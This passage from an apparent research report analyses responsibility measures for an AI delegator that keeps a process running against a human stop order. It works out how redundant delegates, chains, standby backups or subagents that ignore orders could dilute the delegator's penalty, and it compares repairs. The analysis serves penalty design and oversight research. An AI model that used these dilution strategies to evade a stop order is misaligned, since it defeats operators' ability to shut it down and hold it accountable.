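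Prior importance could even reverse the order given by degree of responsibility. When all four players on a team failed, participants held A more responsible if the team had needed all four to succeed than if it had needed only one, although A's degree of responsibility is 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Lagnado and colleagues therefore modelled judged responsibility as a constant plus a weighted combination of prior importance and the degree of responsibility. The model's predictions correlated at 0.90 with the average ratings, compared with 0.77 for the degree alone and 0.67 for prior importance alone. However, replacing the degree with the yes-or-no but-for test lowered the correlation only to 0.89, because the two gave very similar predictions in the situations chosen. In this experiment, the evidence for a graded measure comes mostly from details such as the step from 48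 to 58, which a yes-or-no test can't produce.

In the combined model, judged responsibility for defeating the stop order depends, oddly, on how we describe the team's goal (worked here). Suppose any one of four delegates can keep the process running, and all four do. If we see them as a team trying to defeat the order, one success is enough, so each delegate has a prior importance of 1/4 and a degree of responsibility of 1/4. If we see them as a team that is supposed to obey, the process stops only if all four comply, so each delegate's compliance has a prior importance of 1, while the degree is still 1/4. Averaging the two quantities and leaving out the constant gives a judged responsibility of 1/4 on the first description and 5/8 on the second. An operator who expects every delegate to obey might therefore see much less dilution than the formula gives. This is an extrapolation from games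 in which nobody disobeyed an order or harmed anyone.

### Replacements and influence

An available backup may lower the responsibility of whoever acts, even if the backup never does. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested this in *If not me, then who?* with stories about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. The three always did their part and finished the ship. The stories varied only in how many other villagers could have replaced each of them, from none to three. If each of n replacements would have been available with probability p, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as for unreliable delegates.

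The easier someone was to replace, the less responsibility participants gave them, and the first replacement made the most difference. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the average ratings for craftspeople, and 0.96 in a parallel story about gears in a machine. In a second experiment, the ratings also depended on how likely the replacements were to be available. A simple count of replacements would predict the decline but not this second result.

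But the effect was modest. In the fitted model, an irreplaceable craftsperson gets about 88 points out of 100, and one whom somebody else would certainly have replaced still gets about 60. By contrast, Chockler and Halpern's measure can fall to 1/4 with three certain backups. A model in which replacements make no difference better described 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople. The experiment also measured only credit for successes, and people may treat blame differently. In *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'*, Wu and Gerstenberg correct their statement that they had randomly assigned participants to the two stories. The lack of random assignment weakens comparisons between people and gears, but not the evidence for the effect of replacements within each story.

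In most of these studies, team members act independently, whereas a delegator affects what others do. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments in which people assigned more responsibility to those who could influence other members of a group, and more still if the influencers knew about their potential impact. A delegator that knowingly directs its delegates both influences them and knows it, so people may judge it more harshly than they judge a delegate.

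Language models seem to judge responsibility differently from people. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to assign responsibility to agents who had worked together on a task. The models relied mainly on how much force each agent had exerted, while people considered how hard each had tried and could have tried. The difference appeared when the collaboration failed, which is when a responsibility penalty would matter. Designers who use a language model to assign responsibility should not assume that its answers match human judgement or a formal measure.

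### Behaviour when someone else may cause the harm

People lose nothing by judging others leniently. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested whether people also act on dilution. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, they gave participants a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The details below come from Falk and Szech (2017), a working paper with the same title. "Pivotal" is their word for critical.

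Some participants decided alone. They could take €10, in which case the experimenters would gas one healthy young mouse, or take nothing and save it. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Each member who chose the money got €10, and all eight mice died if at least one member chose it. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, but participants learned this only afterwards.

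A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation per person to a charity for children with cancer. It also added groups whose members chose in turn and knew what those before them had done.

| Experiment | How people decided | Participants | Share taking the money | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Alone | 124 | 46.0% | 46.0% of mice died |
| Mice | Eight at once | 128 | 58.6% | All mice died |
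| Charity | Alone | 121 | 39.7% | 39.7% of donations lost |
| Charity | Eight at once | 120 | 58.3% | All 15 groups lost the donation |
| Charity | Eight in turn | 240 | 72.1% | 28 of 30 groups lost the donation |

The increases over deciding alone are statistically significant in all three group conditions. The comparison may understate the effect of dilution, because a group member who turned out to be critical would kill eight mice instead of one.

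Falk and Szech explain the result with a rule. A person takes the money if its value u exceeds p · c, where c is the moral cost of the harm and p is the person's estimate of the probability of being critical. A delegator that weighs its gain against a responsibility penalty follows a rule of the same form, but here the penalty comes from the person's own conscience. Like the penalty based on a change in probability, this penalty is zero when p = 0.

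Participants' beliefs about their own importance fit this rule. In the mouse groups, when the estimated chance of being critical was 10 percentage points higher, the share taking the money was about 8 points lower. This correlation could arise because people adjust their beliefs to excuse what they have done. To check, Falk and Szech asked uninvolved observers to predict the results of the charity experiment, and the observers' estimates were similar to the participants'.

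Participants greatly overestimated their importance. If each of the seven others in a mouse group refuses the money with probability 0.414, the observed rate, the chance that all seven refuse is about 0.2 per cent (calculated here). Participants' average estimate of this chance was 24.4 per cent, according to Falk and Szech (2016), an earlier version of the paper. People in groups also became more selfish with experience. When the charity groups played a second time after learning the result, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the simultaneous groups and 14.2 in the sequential ones, but by less than one point among people who decided alone.

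Of the 173 people (72.1 per cent) who took the money when choosing in turn, 145 already knew that someone before them had destroyed the donation (calculated from the reported figures), so their own choice did no further harm. Among the 87 people who still had a chance to save it, only 32 per cent took the money, a smaller share than among those who decided alone. Choosing in turn therefore protects the donation only until the first person takes the money, after which almost everyone does.

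Not everyone responded to dilution. About 18 per cent of the mouse-group members who thought they had no chance of being critical still refused the money. Falk and Szech suggest that these people were following a moral rule regardless of the consequences.

### Delegating an unfair decision

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied delegation to a single person, without redundancy. Each group had four players: A, B and two receivers. A could split 20 points fairly, with 5 points each, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 for each receiver. A could also delegate the choice to B, who then had to make it. In some sessions, one receiver could pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the other players. Bartling and Fischbacher used these deductions to measure how responsible the receivers held each player.

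When A made the unfair choice directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B made the same choice, they took only 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. When receivers could punish, 56 per cent of the A players delegated, compared with 17 per cent when punishment was impossible. Delegating gave A an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair choice and 4.73 for the unfair one. Over ten rounds of a repeated version, players delegated more often, but receivers did not learn to punish A more.

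So people will delegate to escape a penalty, but in this experiment delegation didn't make the harm more common. When punishment was possible, the unfair split occurred in 39 per cent of groups where delegation was allowed and 38 per cent of groups where it wasn't (calculated from the experiment's figures). Most of the B players who were given the decision chose the fair split, which obedient delegates would not do if the delegator wanted the unfair one.

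Two variations tested how far A could shift the blame. In one, A could leave the choice to a die with a 40 per cent chance of giving the unfair split. When it gave that split, receivers took 2.98 points from A, less than the 4.64 they took when A chose it directly but much more than when B chose it. In the other, A could only choose the fair split or delegate, and lost 1.53 points when B was unfair, not significantly more than in the main version. Bartling and Fischbacher also cite an experiment by Coffman in which a dictator could leave an intermediary with nothing to share. Observers punished the dictator less for this than for keeping the money directly, even though the intermediary had no real choice.

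Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that explained the punishments better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. When the unfair split occurs, each player's responsibility is that player's share of the total increase in its probability. If the receivers correctly expected how often players would be unfair, A's decision to delegate raised the probability only from 0.39 to 0.40, so A's share is about 2 per cent (calculated for this report). Yet about a quarter of the points that receivers took from the two players came from A, so they blamed A for more than the increase in probability. If B had been certain to choose the unfair split, A would have been fully responsible under the measure.

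### People who choose their own dilution

In all the group experiments, the experimenters fixed the size of the group and the rule for combining choices. One treatment in the 2016 version of Falk and Szech's paper comes closer to a delegator's position, because people could dilute their own role. Each of 110 participants chose a probability from 0 to 100 per cent that a mouse would die and received that percentage of €20. Of these participants, 31.8 per cent chose a probability in between and would never learn whether their mouse had survived. They took longer to decide than those who chose 0 or 100 per cent, which Falk and Szech interpret as a sign of moral conflict.

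The option to choose a probability may also have tempted some people who would otherwise have refused. Of the people given this option, 30.9 per cent saved their mouse for certain. In another treatment, where people had to choose between certain death for €20 and certain survival for no money, 42.7 per cent saved their mouse. The difference is only weakly significant.

But unlike a delegator that adds redundant delegates, these participants diluted their role by making the harm less likely, and they gave up money in proportion. None of these experiments let participants choose how many redundant agents to set up, or penalised them by a formula they could work out in advance. The results show that people respond to dilution that others have arranged, and that some will seek uncertainty for themselves. They do not show how much redundancy an optimiser would build. An optimiser might go further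 than the participants did, since many of them overestimated their own importance and some refused the money even when they thought their choice would change nothing. Neither tendency would restrain an agent that calculates its penalty correctly and has no other objection to the harm.

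## Counting an agent's own actions and its delegates' actions together

A delegator can dilute its penalty when the penalty depends on the single order that carries the most responsibility. The designers could instead base the penalty on all its orders together, or on its orders together with everything its delegates did.

### Adding the degrees of all the orders

The simplest repair is to add the degrees of responsibility. If any one of n delegates is enough to keep the process running, each separate order has degree 1/n, so the total is 1 for any n. The delegator's payoff becomes b − λ − cn, the same as when it gives one order to all the delegates, so each extra delegate lowers it. This also works when delegates are unreliable, because the orders' degrees of blame add up to the probability of the harm.

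However, the total is too high when several delegates have to act. If the stop order fails when at least m of n delegates keep the process running, and all n do, the total is n/(n − m + 1) (worked here). When every delegate is necessary, five delegates give a total of 5 and twenty give 20, although the operator could enforce the stop order by stopping any one of them. The delegator can lower the total by adding redundant delegates. With m = 5, going from 5 delegates to 36 lowers it from 5 to 1.125, even though this makes the harm much harder to prevent. But the total never falls below 1, so a λ of at least b still deters every plan of this kind.

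The overcharge does more damage to useful work. Suppose λ = 1 and a task worth 1 might cause an accident. If the task takes one order, it is worth doing at any risk below 100 per cent, ignoring the cost of delegates. If it takes twenty orders, each necessary for the accident, a 5 per cent risk is enough to rule it out. The agent then has a reason to replace twenty small orders, which a supervisor could check one by one, with a single large one.

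The total can also count the same decision twice. If the model has a variable for the decision to carry out the plan, that decision has degree 1. Each of twenty redundant orders that follow from it has degree 1/2 under the original definition, so the total is 11.

Adding up the degrees does not prevent dilution through standby backups, because the orders that set up unused backups have degree 0. If 31 backups all have to stay idle for the first order to become critical, the total is 1/32, all of it from that first order.

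### An agent's share of a cause

Alechina and colleagues avoid the overcharge by assessing the agent directly. In their definition, an agent's degree of responsibility for the failure of a team plan is the highest value of

a/k,

where k is the number of members in a joint cause plus the number of variables held fixed, and a is how many members of the cause the agent controls. (The paper writes m for a, but m is already the threshold for defeating the stop order.) An agent controls only its own decisions to do or skip its tasks.

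Alechina and colleagues describe a road project in which agent 2 must do preparatory work, agent 1 must then lay cables for the traffic signals, and agent 2 must then surface the road. None of this happens. If agent 1 was also unwilling to do its part, the joint cause consists of all three omissions, so agent 1's degree of responsibility is 1/3 and agent 2's is 2/3. If agent 1 would have laid the cables, the cause consists of agent 2's two omissions, and agent 2's degree is 1. The figures for agent 2 are calculated here.

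For the stop order, this gives the right answer for both redundant delegates and necessary links. Every joint cause consists of n − m + 1 of the delegator's orders, so a = k and the degree is 1 for any n and m (this report's calculation).

But k also includes the variables held fixed, and an agent can increase their number. Triantafyllou and colleagues show this with an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. His policy is to poison the water unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. To save the victim, we have to change his first action and also prevent the second attempt he would have made on finding the water clean, so k = 2.

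The value of a depends on whether the assassin's second action is part of the cause. If it is, a = 2 and his degree is 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that leaving the water alone is an odd cause of death by poisoning. They propose that an action can be part of the cause only if the agent's information state, the information it uses to decide what to do, would have been the same in the hypothetical case. Otherwise the action belongs to the contingency. At his second chance, the assassin would have found clean water instead of poisoned water, so his second action belongs to the contingency. This leaves a = 1 and a degree of 1/2.

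If he had never intended to try again, his degree would be 1. He has halved it by being more determined to kill.

Their revised formula removes the agent's own contingency variables from the denominator:

a/(k − w),

where w is the number of the agent's own actions in the contingency. The assassin's degree is now 1/(2 − 1) = 1, with or without the second attempt. The aim is that an agent should not be able to lower its degree by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change.

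The same calculation, worked here, applies to any number of fallbacks. If the assassin has r later chances and would use each one if the water were still clean, all r have to be blocked. The original formula gives him a degree of responsibility of 1/(r + 1), and the revised one gives 1/(r + 1 − r) = 1. With λ = 10 and 31 fallbacks, his penalty rises from 0.31 to 10. An auditor does not need to find out how many times he would have tried again, because the number no longer affects his degree.

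This protection covers only the agent's own fallbacks. Suppose r accomplices will poison the water if he doesn't. Their actions also belong to the contingency, but the formula doesn't subtract them because they are not his, so his degree is again 1/(r + 1) (calculated here). This calculation takes the accomplices' plans as given. If the model includes his recruitment of them, his degree depends on another part of the revised definition, the rule for combining different causes.

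### Weights and the card-game experiment

An outcome often has many possible combinations of a cause and a contingency. Alechina and colleagues use the combination that gives the agent the highest degree of responsibility. The revised definition instead takes a weighted average over all the combinations, and the designers choose the weights. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that an agent that appears in many causes had more power over the outcome, and that using only the highest degree leaves this out.

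The experiment tested several sets of weights on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. Two agents played two opponents, with four to eight cards per player. For each of 250 games that the agents did not win, a program searched for changes to at most four actions that would have let the agents win.

In one example, each player has five cards and always plays the card equal to the prize, so the game ends in a 0–0 draw. There are 19 combinations of a cause and a contingency that would have given the agents a win. The highest value of a/k is 1 for the first agent and 1/2 for the second. Averaging the revised formula over the 19 combinations with equal weights gives about 0.32 for the first agent and 0.61 for the second (calculated from the paper's list), because the second agent could have changed the result in more ways. The choice of weights therefore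 changes which agent is more responsible.

The experiment mainly measured how often the older definitions of a cause break the rule about information states. In most games where the agents took 12 actions in total, the modified definition wrongly treated at least two actions as parts of causes, and the but-for definition at least three. Correcting for violations of this rule, and of a second rule that excludes needlessly large contingencies, changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the weights.

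All the players followed fixed rules, and none had reason to care about its degree of responsibility. The experiment shows that the definitions give different results in practice, but it did not test whether an agent could deliberately lower its score.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) did not keep the revision. Its method computes the highest value of the original a/k, so the poisoner would again have a degree of 1/2. The paper developed a faster way to search for causes and tested it on three card games, again with fixed policies. In one game, the method found the exact degrees within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search could take more than ten billion.

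### Delegates as separate agents

The revised formula distinguishes an agent's own actions from everyone else's, so it matters whether a delegate is a separate agent. Suppose it is, and the model includes both the delegator's n separate orders and the delegates' execution of them. One success is enough for the harm. To stop the process, we have to change either the order or its execution for every delegate. With two delegates there are four ways to do this:

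| Actions that change | Delegator's share |
|---|---|
| Both orders | 1 |
| Order 1 and execution 2 | 1/2 |
| Execution 1 and order 2 | 1/2 |
| Both executions | 0 |

With equal weights, the delegator's degree is the average, 1/2. In general, there are 2ⁿ sets of n actions, and on average half the actions in a set are orders, so the degree is 1/2 for any number of redundant delegates (worked here). Adding delegates therefore no longer dilutes the delegator's responsibility. But its degree is only 1/2 even with a single delegate, so λ has to be about twice as large to deter it.

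This result holds only if the delegator's information state does not record its earlier orders. In this framework an agent takes one action at a time, so it gives separate orders one after another. If it remembers them, withholding the first order puts it in a different information state when it gives the others, and any later order that also has to change moves from the cause to the contingency. The revised formula takes that order out of the denominator, but it does not count it in the numerator either. A set with j orders, where j is at least 1, then gives the delegator a share of 1/(n − j + 1), and the average over all sets is

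(2 − 2¹⁻ⁿ)/(n + 1).

This is 1/2 for one or two delegates, about 0.18 for ten and about 0.06 for thirty-two (calculated here). With b = 1, λ = 10 and c = 0.01 as before, the harm is profitable again, and the delegator does best with 44 delegates, for a payoff of about 0.12. So a delegator can dilute its responsibility if it remembers what it has ordered, but not if it forgets.

Long chains of command lower the average even without memory. Suppose the delegator gives an order that passes from agent to agent until the last one executes it, with d agents in the chain including the delegator. Any of them could have stopped the process by not passing on or executing the order, so there are d causes with one action each. One of these is the delegator's action, so the delegator's average is 1/d. The average is still 1/d if n redundant chains of this length start from the delegator (worked here).

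A chain of 32 agents gives the delegator a payoff of 1 − 10/32 − 0.31 = 0.38, about the same as 32 redundant delegates gave under Chockler and Halpern's measure. The operator can stop a single chain by breaking any link, but parallel chains are as hard to stop as redundant delegates. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents in long delegation chains may carry out instructions without scrutiny, each acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". Such agents would be enough for the delegator's chain, since each only has to pass the order on.

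Designers can avoid these problems by giving all the weight to the combination with the highest share, which the revised definition allows. The delegator could have prevented the harm by withholding every order, and that combination gives it a share of 1 with or without memory. In a chain, its own order also gives it a share of 1. The revised denominator is still necessary. Under the original formula, a delegator that remembers its orders would have a highest share of only 1/n, because all its orders after the first would be in the contingency.

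### Delegates as part of the delegator

Another solution is to count the delegates' actions as the delegator's own. All orders and executions then belong to one agent, so its share is 1 in every set in the calculations above. Its revised degree is therefore 1 for any number of delegates, any chain length and any weights (worked here). This also works when the delegator created delegates disposed to keep the process running, but the model leaves out the act of creating them. The delegator has no action of its own in that model, but its delegates' actions count as its own.

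A weighted version of the degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern suggest at the end of their paper, can do something similar for single orders. It gives each variable a weight and defines the degree of X as

wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X)),

where wt(W) is the total weight of the variables in the contingency, chosen to be as small as possible. With all weights equal to 1, this is the usual degree.

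Their example is a porch that collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They say that the porch can bear 999 pounds and that each person has degree 1/2. But with that limit both loads are necessary, so each person has degree 1, and weights make no difference because the contingency is empty. The example works if either load alone is enough, say if the porch can bear only 50 pounds. Each person then has an unweighted degree of 1/2, while weights based on the loads give 0.9 and 0.1.

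To prevent dilution, designers could give weight 1 to the order under assessment and weight 0 to every other order, delegate or backup that the delegator controls. By our calculation, an order with r standby backups then has a degree of responsibility of 1/(0 + 1) = 1, as does each of n redundant orders. The penalty should use the highest of these degrees, because adding them would again penalize the delegator too much.

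The following table compares the repairs for an arrangement of twenty. It uses equal weights for the average, and assumes that the delegator does not remember its earlier orders and that every standby backup must stay idle for the first order to become critical. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Arrangement | Highest degree of one order | Sum over orders | Average share, delegates separate | Share, delegates merged |
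|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 redundant delegates | 1/20 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 20 necessary links | 1 | 20 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 active delegate, 19 standby delegates | 1/20 | 1/20 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chain of 20 agents including the delegator | 1 | 1 | 1/20 | 1 |
| 1 delegate, 19 outside co-causes | 1/20 | 1/20 | 1/40 | 1/20 |

Merging assigns the delegator full responsibility in every case except the last, in which independent agents would have caused the harm anyway. In that case, adding delegates would raise the delegator's share instead of lowering it. If the delegator has n delegates and there are q outside agents, its share is n/(n + q), so twenty delegates alongside the nineteen outside agents would give it a share of 20/39.

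### Which agents count as delegates

Merging works only if the designers can write a rule that identifies which agents belong to the delegator. If the rule is too narrow, the delegator will use agents that fall outside it. If the rule is too broad, the delegator will be penalized for other agents' decisions and will have a reason to interfere with them.

Some contracts already use a very broad rule. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) finds that the terms of service of AI tools treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, so the user is responsible for the output however much the agent did on its own. The paper calls this rule incomplete and suggests recording separately who initiated, approved and executed each action. If the operator in the stop order is also the user, such terms would make the operator responsible for the failure of their own order.

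A narrower rule could count a delegate's actions as the delegator's only if the delegate was unable to refuse. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) notes that when people delegate a task, responsibility usually passes to the delegate along with power over the task. It argues that starting a program is different, because a program cannot oppose its own activation and so cannot accept the task. By this test, a script that the delegator runs is part of the delegator, while a contractor who knowingly takes the job is a separate agent.

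Language models are harder to classify, because they can refuse but may not know what they are being asked to do. In the delegation experiment by Ying and colleagues, the subordinate sees only the instruction that the principal passes on, not the original task or the principal's reasoning, and the principal can leave out sensitive context or disguise the purpose. A delegate told only to restart a certain program every minute might never learn that a human had ordered the program to stop, in which case its ability to refuse is no reason to treat it as a separate agent.

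Asking instead whether the delegator controls the delegate would reward a delegator for giving up control. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows this for a related kind of penalty, which charges an agent for gaining too much power to change its surroundings. A robot wants to press a blue button but must take a long detour, because the penalty rises if it gets too close to a red one. It therefore builds a second robot and sends that one by the short route. The penalty still applies if the second robot obeys orders, since the first could have the red button pressed at any time by shouting "go south!" The first robot can escape the penalty by making the second one ignore orders. For the stop order, a delegator could similarly build delegates that keep the process running and ignore all later instructions, including the delegator's.

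Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes a formula that has this effect even with a single delegate. Each agent in a chain passes on a fraction α of its authority and keeps accountability in proportion to the authority it retains. If the delegator and the next two agents each pass on 0.9, the delegator's share is 0.1, the next two agents have 0.09 and 0.081, and the last has 0.729. (The delegator's share must be the remainder, because the other agents' shares add up to the fraction it passes on, not to one as Sun states.) A delegator that passes on all its authority has a share of 0. If the responsibility penalty used this share, a delegator with one fully autonomous delegate would get a payoff of 0.99 at any λ (calculated here).

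The difficulties are different for each kind of agent:

- **Copies.** Copies that the delegator made of itself are the clearest case for merging. But suppose 32 users each run the same model, and every copy decides on its own to keep the process running. No copy ordered or created the others, so each has 31 outside co-causes and a degree of 1/32. The designers could merge all copies of the same program, which would hold each user's agent responsible for what the others did.
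- **Hired agents.** An agent might hire others that work for many clients, and merging would make it responsible for choices that they made for their own reasons. The law has a narrower option. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) discusses negligent selection, in which a principal is liable because it failed to take reasonable care in choosing an agent that then harmed someone. The principal answers for its own choice, and the hired agent remains separate.
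- **Persuaded strangers.** Like Stringer, who lied to Omar about Mouzone, a delegator might give others a reason to cause the harm without ordering them to, and the law may treat their free decisions as breaking the link. In a causal model, persuasion can work just like an order. If the strangers would not have acted without it, the delegator's highest share is 1 without any merging, provided that the model includes the persuasion.
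- **Delegates of delegates.** If only the delegator's direct delegate counts as part of it, a chain of d agents gives the merged pair an average share of 2/d, which still falls as the chain lengthens (worked here). Merging therefore has to continue down the whole chain. In practice it may be hard to find out who is in the chain, since *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes tracing who caused an outcome across several agents as a largely open problem.

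There may be no rule that covers all these cases. Stuart Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, calls identifying a subagent in general "a very tricky unsolved problem" and suspects that it has no solution. One reply to the comment is that a penalty does not need to identify subagents if it measures change from the state before the agent created any. Armstrong also warns that the penalty a subagent triggers must be larger than the penalty for not creating it, so showing that it triggers one is not enough.

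For the stop order, the equivalent comparison is between what happened and what would have happened if the delegator had given no orders, created no agents and persuaded nobody. This assesses the delegator's whole course of action. It counts what copies, hired agents and strangers did only if they acted because of the delegator. The designers no longer need a list of delegates, but they need a model that predicts what all those agents would have done without the delegator. The comparison also includes unintended effects, such as when the delegator publishes a useful program and strangers later use it to keep the process running. A penalty based on the degree of blame would count such effects only to the extent that the delegator expected them or should have.

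## Dividing a fixed total of blame with the Shapley value

Another way to prevent dilution is to fix the total blame for a harm and then divide it among the agents involved. Adding a delegate can then change the shares but not the total. The usual rule for such divisions is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint effort among its participants.

### Average contributions over all orders of arrival

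The rule needs a function v that gives a value to every group of agents. For blame, v(S) can be the probability of the harm when only the agents in group S act to bring it about. We imagine the agents arriving one at a time and credit each with the amount it adds to v. That amount usually depends on who arrived earlier, so an agent's Shapley share is the average of the amounts it adds over all possible orders of arrival.

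Suppose delegate A keeps the process running with probability 0.8 and delegate B does so with probability 0.5, independently. If both act, the probability of the harm is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B, then A | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each row adds up to 0.9, because the agents together always raise v from 0 to 0.9. With t agents, the share of agent i is

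Σ [|S|! (t − |S| − 1)! / t!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. If v can only be 0 or 1, one agent in each order makes the harm certain, and an agent's share is the proportion of orders in which it is that agent.

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, unlike Shapley shares, have no fixed total. They add up to 11/6 in an 11–0 election and to 6 in a 6–5 election. Each winning voter's Shapley share is 1/11 in the 11–0 election and 1/6 in the 6–5 election, so the shares add up to 1 in both (calculated for this report). Shapley shares don't distinguish two redundant delegates from two necessary links, since each gets 1/2 in either case. Zimmerman rejected the picture of moral responsibility as a "pie" with a fixed total, but designers could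 still use a fixed total as a rule for setting penalties.

### Blaming the group first

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) applies the Shapley value to the fishermen problem, in which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's single-agent measure assigns each fisherman almost no blame. In the paper's version, all hundred fishermen overfish, and the fish die out if at least ten do.

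Their solution compares the actual situation with one that the fishermen could have brought about by coordinating, for example by agreeing on fines for overfishing. The group's blameworthiness is the resulting drop in the probability of the harm, adjusted for cost as in the single-agent measure. If the alternative would have cost the group x more, we multiply the drop by (N − x)/N. We again use the alternative that gives the highest value. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination may cost nearly N, and the group has little blame. If fines would be effective and cost little, its blameworthiness is close to 1.

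Friedenberg and Halpern then require three things of any rule that divides this blame among individuals:

- **Efficiency.** The individual shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Renaming the agents does not change what each of them bears.
- **Strong monotonicity.** If an agent adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as in another, its share in the first scenario is at least as large.

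The economist H. Peyton Young had proved that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. If coordination is easy and the fishermen are in identical positions, each bears about 0.01 (calculated for this report). Each share is still small, but together they now add up to nearly 1 instead of nearly 0.

Efficiency applies only to the full set of agents. Five fishermen who could not have saved the fish without the others have little blameworthiness as a group of five, even though each has a share of the whole group's blame.

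Because the total is fixed, an agent that lowers its own share raises someone else's. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven in which a bill needs four votes and fails because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and that members could raise that chance by applying social pressure, at a cost of 100 each. Her blameworthiness is 0.073 if changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000, and 0.120 if it would have cost her 500. The committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 in both cases. A delegator that raised the cost of its own withdrawal could similarly shift blame to the other agents.

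An individual's share can rise while the total falls. If the same member had thought social pressure worked less well, the committee's blameworthiness would have fallen to 0.317, but her share would have risen to 0.079 because her own vote would have mattered more.

The definition allows only one action per agent, so the model must represent a delegator that sends twenty orders as one agent with a single combined action. This already removes the dilution that comes from assessing each order separately.

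### Groups that face opposition

Mu and Najib also use Shapley shares, but their v(S) measures how far a group S can force the harm regardless of what the other agents do. It is the lowest probability of the harm that the agents outside S could achieve if the members of S kept to their actual strategies.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow and neither brakes, so they collide. Braking would have failed to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. The cars collide only if neither stops.

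| Cars that keep to not braking | What the others do | Probability of a collision, v |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| Both | – | 1 |

If car 1 arrives first, it adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48, and if it arrives second, it adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Its share is the average, 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.08 or 0.4, so its share is 0.24. Car 1 bears more because it had the better chance of stopping.

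The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the probability of a collision would have been 0.12 even if both cars had done their best. Mu and Najib divide only the avoidable part. If both cars brake and still collide, each has a share of 0.

Friedenberg and Halpern's approach gives the same shares if we ignore costs and let each group change only its own members' actions (this report's calculation). By braking, car 1 could have lowered the probability of a collision by 0.8, car 2 could have lowered it by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. Car 1's share is then (0.8 + 0.48)/2 = 0.64, as before. The two methods agree in general under these assumptions, because an agent's contribution in one calculation equals its contribution in the other when the agents are added in reverse order.

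Mu and Najib build the share directly into each agent's objective:

utility = expected payoff − λ × the agent's share.

If car 2 does not brake, braking by car 1 lowers the probability of a collision by 0.8. With λ = 10, it also reduces car 1's penalty from 6.4 to 0 (calculated for this report). The penalty therefore reflects only four fifths of the difference car 1 could have made (6.4 out of 10 × 0.8 = 8), so λ has to be correspondingly larger to deter car 1 from failing to brake.

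Dividing a fixed total of blame prevents the responsibility gaps that redundancy creates under other measures. If two factories each dump enough pollutant to kill the fish, each has a Shapley share of 1/2. If the second source is natural, the fish would have died whatever the factory did, so there is no avoidable harm to divide and the factory's share is 0. This matches the exception for natural fires in the *Kingston* case.

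### Shares under delegation

Suppose the process keeps running only if the delegator gives the order and at least one of n reliable delegates carries it out. The shares below were calculated for this report using Mu and Najib's v. The number of separate messages the delegator sends does not affect them, because v depends on each agent's whole strategy.

The harm becomes certain once the delegator and at least one delegate have arrived. If the delegator arrives first, the delegate that arrives second makes the harm certain. If the delegator arrives at any later point, at least one delegate is already there, so the delegator makes it certain. Of the n + 1 equally likely positions for the delegator, n are not the first. Its share is therefore

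n/(n + 1),

and the n delegates split the remaining 1/(n + 1) equally, for 1/(n(n + 1)) each.

Adding redundant delegates now raises the delegator's share of the blame, from 1/2 with one delegate to 20/21 with twenty. With b = 1, c = 0.01 and λ = 10 as before, the delegator's payoff falls from −4.01 to −8.72. Any λ above 1.98 deters the delegator, however many redundant delegates it uses.

If all n delegates are necessary, the agent that arrives last makes the harm certain. Each of the n + 1 agents is equally likely to be last, so the delegator's share is

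1/(n + 1).

Adding necessary links therefore dilutes the Shapley share almost exactly as adding redundant delegates dilutes the degree of responsibility. With λ = 10, the delegator's payoff is highest, at about 0.38, with 31 necessary links. λ would have to exceed 25.5 to deter the delegator at every n.

In general, if at least m of the n delegates must act for the harm to occur, the delegator makes the harm certain when at least m of them arrive before it. This happens in n − m + 1 of its n + 1 equally likely positions, so its share is (n − m + 1)/(n + 1). The numerator is the number of delegates the operator would have to stop to prevent the harm, which is also the denominator of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.

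| Delegates (n) | Number needed (m) | Degree of responsibility of each separate order | Delegator's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
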